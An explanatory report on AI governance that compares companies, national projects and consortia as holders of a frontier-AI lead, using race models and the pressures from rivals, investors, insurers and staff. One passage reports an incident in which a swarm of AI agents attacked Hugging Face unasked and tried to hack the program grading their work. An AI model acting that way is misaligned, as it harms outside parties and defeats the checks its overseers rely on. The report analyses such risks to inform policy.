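# Safety incentives of companies, governments and consortia at the AI frontier

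## Set out the three kinds of lead-holder and the choices they face

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems yet built, or close to it. The handful of companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now use their current models to help develop the next ones. Researchers, and some of the companies' own leaders, fear that people could lose control of such systems, or that the systems could come to improve themselves faster than anyone can check the results. If one organisation holds a clear lead when that danger arrives, its leaders will have to decide how much of the lead to give up for safety. Researchers in AI governance disagree about whether a company, a national government or an international project should hold that lead. Much of their argument concerns legitimacy and the concentration of power. A narrower question is which of the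 three would be most likely to slow down, spend money and effort on making its systems safe, and let outsiders check them.

### Who could hold a lead

A lead-holder is an organisation whose AI systems are ahead of everyone else's by a margin it could choose to give up. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research group Forethought, names a private company, a single government-led project and an international consortium as the possible first builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) makes much the same distinction. In all three cases, the holder is whoever can order a training run to start or stop, even if someone else carries it out.

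A company holds a lead when its own managers take those decisions, as at Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors, customers, staff and courts press the managers but do not decide for them. The company could still lose control to its government. Forethought points out that a government has far more force than a company, can watch what it does and can seize it or threaten to, while a company can do none of this to a government. Forethought expects that a government would step in if a private company were about to build AGI, and would then be running a hastily set up national project.

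A national project is one government's programme. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, but the Army was in charge. No government has announced a frontier model of its own. A government that only buys AI from a company or regulates the company is not a lead-holder, although a regulator that could block a training run would come close to sharing the company's position as lead-holder.

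A consortium is a project or agreement in which several states or firms share control of decisions. The usual example is CERN, the physics laboratory that European states fund and govern together. Another is Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models a draft treaty on Intelsat. Firms could form a looser consortium by agreeing on common limits to what they train, though in the United States such a pact may need government support to be lawful.

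### What a lead is and why it matters near the brink

A lead is the time the nearest rival would need to reach the holder's present capability. A company with a four-month lead could stop building more capable systems for three months and still be ahead, if its rivals kept to their pace and nobody stole its model. Its lead would shrink to one month, but it could use the three months to test its systems, repair them or let others examine them. A company that is level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it slows down.

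The length of a lead depends on whom the holder counts as a rival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On that scale he called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost unfriendly to him. If his estimates are right, a company that counts other American companies as rivals has a lead of a few months at most. The American government, or a group of American companies under one binding agreement, could count only Chinese developers as rivals and might have two or three times as long with the same technology.

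Theft can also wipe out a lead. A rival that copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, catches up without doing the research. Spending on security therefore protects time the lead-holder could later use for caution.

The brink is the period just before AI systems could escape human control or carry out AI research without people. Loss of control already has a small-scale precedent. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a more capable swarm, equally at odds with its developers' wishes, could have caused a catastrophe.

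The other danger is full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement. Developers think this could happen soon. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that today's AI cannot yet do it but may be able to in the near future, and a week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

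Extra time is worth more as models approach critical levels of capability. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have had few alignment failures to study. Current models do show such failures. He believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used them for alignment. Forethought makes a similar case for giving one project a temporary monopoly, because being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

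But the reward for pressing on grows as well. Forethought describes how the first project to build AGI could gain an irreversible advantage over the rest of the world if progress then became fast enough. A lead-holder that believes this has a reason to guard its lead just when using it for safety would do the most good. It may also fear that a less careful rival would gain the advantage instead. Much of the disagreement over the three kinds of lead-holder is about which of them could resist this reasoning.

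### What counts as caution

**Slowing down** means building more capable systems later than the holder otherwise would have, giving up some of its lead. The baseline is the holder's own schedule, which outsiders seldom see. Anthropic has put off pre-training of its next model, the first and usually most expensive stage of building it, from November 2026 to January 2027. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay and said that it could run longer. This counts as slowing down if the November date was a real plan and the company did not fill the six weeks with other capabilities work, but only someone inside Anthropic could confirm either condition.

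Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause costs it revenue, but its researchers can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so a release pause alone need not slow development near the brink.

Anthropic's other measure addresses this internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the offer close to worthless in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick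 fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now says 85 would have been a more accurate figure.

Some arithmetic supports him. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, come between the take-off of self-improvement and the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, which over six generations would total 360 to 540 days. The difference roughly measures how much more caution Amodei would accept if a law bound his rivals too.

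Proposals and ordinary delays can also be mistaken for slowing down. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits on capability, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backs the idea, but OpenAI gives up nothing until it stops at a limit. A consortium whose members spend a year arguing over a budget loses a year of its lead without making anything safer.

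**Investing in alignment** means putting people, computing power and time into making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. It is best measured as a share of the holder's total effort, because alignment staff can double in number while their share shrinks. The work also has to be able to change what the holder trains or deploys. According to Diario TI, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow, including people who lead work on capabilities. Moving those leaders is a sacrifice. But the figures combine four kinds of work, and turning them into a share would require the size of the whole technical staff.

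Spending on misuse filters and on security against theft can be mistaken for spending on alignment. Filters that stop customers from misusing a chatbot protect the public and the company's reputation, but they do little to stop a model from pursuing its own goals inside the company. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, which should make its models harder to steal and may make it harder for a misbehaving model to escape, but these fixes don't give the models the right goals. A government is also tempted to count work on making a weapon obey orders as alignment, even though the orders may be reckless.

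**Accepting outside scrutiny** means letting people the holder does not control see what it is doing, report what they find and have some influence on what happens next. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with employee-like access. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He cites banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. By November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

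Much scrutiny falls short of this. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values the risk reports that companies publish, partly because they often contain things that embarrass the companies. But thezvi warns that a company could easily game such a report, and that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law, SB 53, alongside the policy it treats as its real one. Third parties now routinely test models before release, but a bad result need not stop anything. thezvi also complains that companies have let in embedded evaluators without full employee-like access, in part to protect intellectual property.

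Tests at release come too late if the danger lies in what a model does inside the organisation that built it. Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would let regulators block either step.

The same standard applies to governments and consortia. When a government inspects its own project, the inspectors are insiders too, unless they answer to a court, a legislature or another state. Members of a consortium can watch one another, but this helps only if a member that objects can stop the work.

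### How to compare the holders

A lead-holder's incentives give a first prediction of how it will behave. They include who pays the holder, who can dismiss its leaders, what it loses if a rival passes it and who is harmed by an accident. Race models, which treat safety as something competitors can trade for speed, help to estimate the competitive pressure. The prediction can then be checked against what holders of that type have done. Actions that required a sacrifice are the strongest evidence, promises are weaker, and calls for other people to act are very weak.

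A lead-holder's choices may also depend on who runs it. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic put off its next training run, while Google, according to Freedom Bunker, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Both are American companies competing for many of the same customers, so being a company cannot by itself explain the difference. Amodei's convictions may explain part of it, as may the two firms' finances or their positions in the race.

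Comparing several lead-holders of the same type under different leaders can separate the effects of the type from those of the person. Another test is whether a practice would survive a new chief executive or president. Anthropic's recent measures do poorly on that test so far, because Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. The pressures on the company will outlast him. A photograph with BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) records Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November, eleven days before he published the essay. Whoever runs the company next will answer to public shareholders. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

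There is much more evidence about companies than about governments or consortia. Companies hold the frontier, partly because of cost. Belfield expected in 2024 that training runs would soon be too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. Companies' delays, releases and accidents can be studied. Governments have so far mostly regulated frontier AI and bought it, so a forecast of how a government would run its own project has to rely on how governments have handled other dangerous technologies, especially nuclear weapons.

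No consortium had built a frontier model by early December 2026. The closest thing to an attempt is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven European states launched in Paris on 2 December. The French presidency called it historic in its communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The states plan a public consortium that will own a non-profit laboratory, whose managers will hire the researchers and choose the projects, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The laboratory's planned research includes models of the physical world, simulation and new learning methods.

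The founders estimate that the first phase will have more than €1 billion in resources, some of it as computing time and engineering help. The states are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, which would keep about 11,400 of them running around the clock. Belfield thought that a frontier run in 2030 might need tens of millions of these processors. Industrial partners will also contribute computing time but have not said how much. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

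CERN itself has entered the field, but with a narrower aim. In October it agreed with the French company Mistral to build Flare, a model that will learn from billions of simulated particle collisions and help physicists identify particles, as CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* (2026) reports.

The evidence on consortia consists of plans and the records of older bodies such as CERN and Intelsat, which did other work under other pressures. Comparing these plans with companies' records, which include their failures, unfairly favors the plans, because a draft treaty has had no chance to fail.

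## Estimate the pressure to cut corners

When a leader slows down, its rivals gain on it. How careful it can be without losing its lead depends on how far behind they are and what they would risk to overtake it. Race models help identify the facts that give a leader room to be careful, but they can't forecast what Anthropic or the American government will do.

Many of them build on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

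### How much caution a leader can afford

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

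A team counts its own success as 1 and a disaster as 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity. At enmity 0 it does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity is therefore what the team loses when a rival wins safely, divided by what it loses in a disaster. Two companies can compete fiercely and still have low enmity if both would much rather lose the market than lose control of AI. A team's enmity also falls if it starts to fear disaster more, even if it minds losing to its rival as much as before.

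Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader wants as much safety as it can get, because a disaster would ruin its own victory. But if it takes too many precautions, the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader wins, and the runner-up can expect a payoff of (1 − enmity) × the leader's safety. To overtake, the runner-up has to make up the whole lead by cutting its own precautions. Its safety level, which is also its expected payoff from winning, would then be at most the leader's safety minus the lead. So it stays behind as long as

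(1 − enmity) × leader's safety ≥ leader's safety − lead

Subtracting the leader's safety from both sides and rearranging gives

leader's safety ≤ lead ÷ enmity

The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is the lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The lead must be in the same units as safety, so it is a fraction of the time full precautions would add. Suppose they would add 12 months, the lower end of the extra time that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Suppose also the lead is three months, which fits his estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The lead is then 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25.

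| Enmity | Leader's safety | Months spent on caution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 12 | 0% |

With a three-month lead, the leader can spend up to three months on caution and still win at enmity 1, six months at enmity 0.5, and a full year at enmity 0.25. In the 0.5 case, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.25 to overtake the leader, and it does just as well by letting the leader finish with a 50% chance of success.

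The runner-up's enmity limits how cautious the leader can be. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their condition describes the runner-up's choice. A leader that cares little about winning still has to hurry if the team behind it would risk a disaster to get ahead.

The percentages rest on the extreme assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about rival states, puts the risk at 15% for a state that races with standard safety. The months in the table are a better guide than the percentages.

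### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings. In the public setting, which the example above uses, every team knows all the teams' capabilities. In the private setting, each team knows only its own, and in the no-information setting, no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information setting was close to the truth, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's frontier companies are somewhere between the private and public settings. Anyone can test the models they release, but outsiders know much less about the models they use internally.

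The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster if full precautions delay a team by 12 months and the teams' capabilities differ by up to 24 months.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every column, partly because they shorten the lead. The average gap between the best team and the next best is eight months with two teams and four months with five. The exception is the private setting when skill matters far more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and extra teams make a weak team less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would also lower enmity.

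Information can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or just add risk to a race it would have won anyway. In the private setting, strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble, so a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too. In the public setting, two strong teams that are close together will both cut corners, and a close pair is more common than a field in which everyone is weak. But the private setting is more dangerous when enmity is low and the teams' capabilities are more alike. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and capabilities that differ by at most 12 months, the risk is 42% in the public setting and 56% in the private one.

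All of this information concerns capability. If an outside evaluator publishes how strong a company's unreleased model is, rivals also learn where they stand, which could add to the pressure. A report on whether the company keeps its safety promises doesn't have that effect. But secrecy can also undermine the trust that agreements need, as Armstrong and colleagues note. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

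### When luck decides the winner

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage is worth a great deal. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races that the weaker side sometimes wins. A race is decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory very likely. Suppose full precautions take 12 months, and a state with an even chance of winning cuts corners to gain three. In a highly decisive race (10 on the paper's scale), its chance rises to 92%. At 1 on the scale, its chance rises only to 56%, and few states would risk a disaster for that.

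Luck also changes how information affects safety. In the plotted case, with two states and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer, mainly because a state that learns it is far behind competes less.

They find examples in the history of weapons. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The case shows how much harm a mistake about a rival's position can do, but it fits the model only loosely, since much of the danger came from the number of missiles rather than from careless development.

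The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb would work. Funding rose sharply, and the Americans tested a bomb in 1945 although Edward Teller, one of the physicists, had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. AI developers could also become more certain about what works as they get close to success, which would add to the pressure from the growing prize.

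Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by running a dangerous test before the winner finishes. Each state then spends less on safety, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and can't protect itself from the other's carelessness. This describes AI better than the original model, since a company in third place can also lose control of its systems.

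### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that can, at each stage, deploy the technology they have or wait until they understand it better. Deploying too early may cause a disaster for both. If the two are bitter rivals and the laggard has a real chance of winning with the technology it has, it takes the risk of deploying early, since it will probably lose if it waits. Once it catches up, it can compete without taking such a large risk, so a tie can be safer than a gap. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is too far behind, it holds back, and the danger grows as the gap narrows.

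This complicates the rule that a longer lead is safer. In the 2013 model, the runner-up does no harm when it loses. Here, a leader with a medium-sized lead over a desperate rival may be in the most dangerous position, and it has a reason to hurry to finish before the rival causes a disaster. Companies and governments can use the same reasoning to excuse their own haste, so an assessor should ask for evidence that the rival is close and reckless.

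People seem to behave somewhat like Stafford's laggards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that they reacted to their opponent's earlier moves. The players were not running AI companies, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size.

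Roussel and colleagues also find that, for some values in their model, a leader that fears disaster and is likely to win anyway pauses, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and races. Both sides pause only if both think that losing control would be bad enough. When the two are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear disaster, both race.

Safety work can also backfire. In Stafford and colleagues' example with an enmity of 0.3, both states wait if deploying their most powerful technology carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, and they deploy a weaker, safer version if the laggard catches up. If research cuts that chance below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the total risk can go up. An AI company that invests in alignment and then uses the results to justify a faster schedule could raise the total risk in the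 same way. An assessor has to look at how a holder uses its extra safety as well as how much it spends on safety.

### Whether a state should race at all

These models assume that the players want to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) question this for states. They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing: that artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms people at almost every mental task) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first.

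Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage, racing to build it is extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has a reason to attack the leading country's data centres before the project is finished. To give a decisive advantage, the technology would also have to improve too quickly for other states to catch up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

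Many supporters of racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only for fear of being left behind. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Inspections therefore need not be perfect if both sides think racing is terrible, but they have to be much better if both think it is only somewhat worse than restraint.

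Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational state could race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. An agreement that pushed the 20% below 10% would reverse the decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that when a state races, its opponents become more likely to race, so the 20% depends partly on what the United States does.

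The argument is strongest for a government that already believes in the danger. If a president thinks the chance of losing control is 1% and no rival would dare to attack, the same calculation favours racing, and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

### What the models leave out

All of these models assume that a team knows how dangerous its technology is. Real teams disagree about this, sometimes internally. If the leader is the team that takes the danger least seriously, it will think it has already done enough for safety, and no lead is long enough to correct that. Enmity has the same weakness because it depends on how bad a team believes a rival's victory would be. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

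The models also treat each team as one person with one set of goals. An AI company has founders, investors and researchers who would lose different things if a rival won, and a government has agencies with their own budgets to protect. Projects can also continue after the original reason for them is gone. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite former military analyst Daniel Ellsberg's point that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

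Staff can refuse to cut corners, whereas in the models a team can always trade safety for speed at a fixed rate. If researchers leave or stop work when their managers cut corners, the team gains less speed than it expected, and some of its expertise may go to a rival. This makes recklessness less attractive, but only if the staff know what is happening and are hard to replace. Customers who prefer a safer product also make recklessness less attractive, which is the basis of the idea of a race to the top.

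Finally, the players in the 2013 model can't make binding promises. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) adds a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the prize for winning is large, such a pact works only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow. Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises can bind states whose survival is at stake, and put their hopes in inspections.

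### Four questions for any holder

Based on the models, the questions to ask are how long the holder's lead is, who is second, how bad losing would be and how much caution would set the holder back. The estimate of the lead should be in months and allow for theft. It should also cover whether the holder knows its position, because a leader that wrongly thinks it is behind will act that way, as the United States did in 1957.

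The runner-up matters as much as the leader, so an assessor needs to know whether it is close enough to win by taking risks and whether its leaders fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies fear disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy cuts more corners against an autocracy than against another democracy. Their evidence for the assumption comes from how democracies treat casualties in war, which is very different from AI, so it is better to assess the particular rival than to rely on its type of government.

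To judge how bad losing would be, an assessor should compare it with a disaster and ask who inside the organisation would bear the loss. Losing a year's sales is very different from losing a war. Firms can also lower the stakes by credibly promising in advance to share out extremely large profits from AI, because each firm then loses less if a rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model to cover such promises.

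The time its full precautions take is the figure a holder can do most to change by itself. With a three-month lead and an enmity of 1, a holder whose full precautions take 12 months can reach a safety level of 0.25. If better tools and tests prepared in advance cut that time to six months, the same lead would allow a level of 0.5. A holder that is serious about slowing down should already have estimated how many months its precautions would take and be able to show how it reached that estimate.

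## Judge a company by what rivals, investors and staff reward

Whether a company's managers use its lead to be more cautious depends on what they would lose by doing so. Most of the company's investors, customers and staff would rather see it lose a market than lose control of an AI system, but few ever face that choice. Instead, they choose which model to buy, which shares to hold and where to work, and those choices put pressure on the managers.

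### Rivals and customers

Rivals push a company towards speed. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft IPO prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". New models bring in usage, and therefore revenue. According to InvestmentNews' *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*, Anthropic argued in a June 2026 paper that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This is the runner-up problem from the race models. The company said it would slow down or pause if other leading developers and governments accepted the same conditions.

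Customers can reward caution when it improves the product. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In April 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public and offered it to selected organisations. Fortune (2026) reported early estimates that the company could charge them about five times as much as for the model's predecessor.

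Customers can only pay for the safety they can see. A bank can tell whether a model follows instructions, but not how carefully Anthropic is training the next one. Customers also move to better models. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slow growth partly to how its models compared with OpenAI's. Many customers can stop spending at any time, and the five biggest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether American companies will loosen their safeguards as they face Chinese models that answer almost anything.

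Published research gives a rough picture of which safety work these incentives encourage. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They considered whether each kind of work would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The largest group, 39% of the papers, was about improving human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful. In one paper, to test safety methods, researchers deliberately built small models that misbehave. None of the 80 papers was specifically about the risks of many AI systems interacting, such as the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents two years later. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more reason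 to study these risks.

The count leaves out unpublished work, and companies have reasons to keep some safety research private. It also predates the incidents of 2026, which have given companies a commercial reason to study swarms. Still, it suggests that companies will underinvest in safety problems that don't yet affect their products.

### Investors, courts and insurers

Shareholders can lose only what they invested. thezvi jokes that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and bonds will perform identically. A share price can therefore reflect sales lost to a delay, but it can hardly reflect how much worse human extinction is than bankruptcy. Investors do care about smaller failures. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), that the immediate question about misbehaving models was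 whether AI companies could keep growing. Investors therefore give managers reason both to prevent embarrassing incidents and to keep releasing models.

Anthropic's contracts for computing power add to the pressure. The Los Angeles Times puts these commitments at about $500 billion, and thezvi puts them at about $800 billion. Anthropic can't cancel many of them, so a pause would cut its income without cutting these bills. But at the end of June it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover almost two years of payments with no revenue if $500 billion fell due evenly over seven years. Payments may bunch up, and the larger estimate would shorten the period, but a delay of a few months would not bankrupt the company. Its managers have more reason to fear that a delay would lose them their place at the frontier.

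Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it does. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he also wants regulation because he doesn't think liability is enough. thezvi agrees. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once the damages would bankrupt it, an accident ten times worse costs its shareholders nothing more. Courts also act after the harm, which is too late if people have permanently lost control of AI.

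Insurers could fill part of this gap, since they charge careless clients more and can refuse to cover them. But Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurance can therefore encourage companies to prevent ordinary accidents, but it does little to prevent the worst ones.

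A company's reputation depends partly on its rivals. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause a backlash against the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless firm therefore bears only part of the damage from its own accident, and careful firms bear some of the rest. This gives careful firms a selfish reason to support laws that bind everyone, which may be one reason Anthropic supports them.

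### Staff who can leave

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and thezvi reports revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. Losing even a few dozen of its best people would hurt. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. OpenAI lost an expert to a competitor that he presumably thought safer.

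Jacob Coxon did pre-training research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 and left the AI industry, saying that neither company was acting responsibly, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Neither company gained from his objection. Staff can reward the safest firm only if they think at least one firm is safe enough to work for.

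Many employees also own shares, so they have a reason to want growth. Their bargaining power may also shrink when it matters most. According to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, the company rated Claude on its own index as leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If AI systems take over most of the research, the company can do without the researchers who object.

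### The race to the top and its critics

Amodei argues that these pressures can favour safety if one company sets an example, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When a company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose it partly for that reason. Amodei asks each new recruit to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks the Race to the Top is a powerful way to counteract it.

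Amodei admits a tension in this strategy. The leading company has the most influence over the others, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the strategy still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, thinks this concession undermines the case for being in front. He thinks Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and that its example encourages others to do both. He believes even the safest practices on offer are inadequate, so the world gets faster progress and too little safety. Anthropic could set an example from second place, so it doesn't need to lead. He also distrusts some of the evidence from recruits, because a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its values. Rivals may therefore overestimate how much those values matter to other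 candidates.

There is some evidence that companies copy each other. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safeguards that tighten as models become more dangerous, in September 2023, and other leading companies then wrote their own, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. But announcements spread most easily. A rival can publish a policy in a few weeks and satisfy a job candidate with it, while stopping when the policy requires it is expensive and happens later, mostly out of sight.

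Nobody has published a measurement of the effect Amodei describes or of how much Anthropic has accelerated its rivals. Amodei could answer Mowshowitz that a company in second place has no lead to give up for the sake of caution. That is true, but it justifies being in front only if the leader does give up some of its lead, and the number of rivals that adopt its vocabulary is weak evidence that it does.

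### Evidence from proteins and nuclear plants

Researchers have measured how competition and profit affect quality in two other fields. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The Protein Data Bank, where these scientists deposit their results, records objective measures of each structure's quality, so Hill and Stein could compare rushed and unrushed work.

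Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein structure looked before anyone solved it. Scientists competed more over the structures that looked more important, finished them faster and produced worse models of them. These differences were smaller among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race for credit caused much of the drop in quality. In an early version of the paper, Hill and Stein estimated the cost of improving the poor structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

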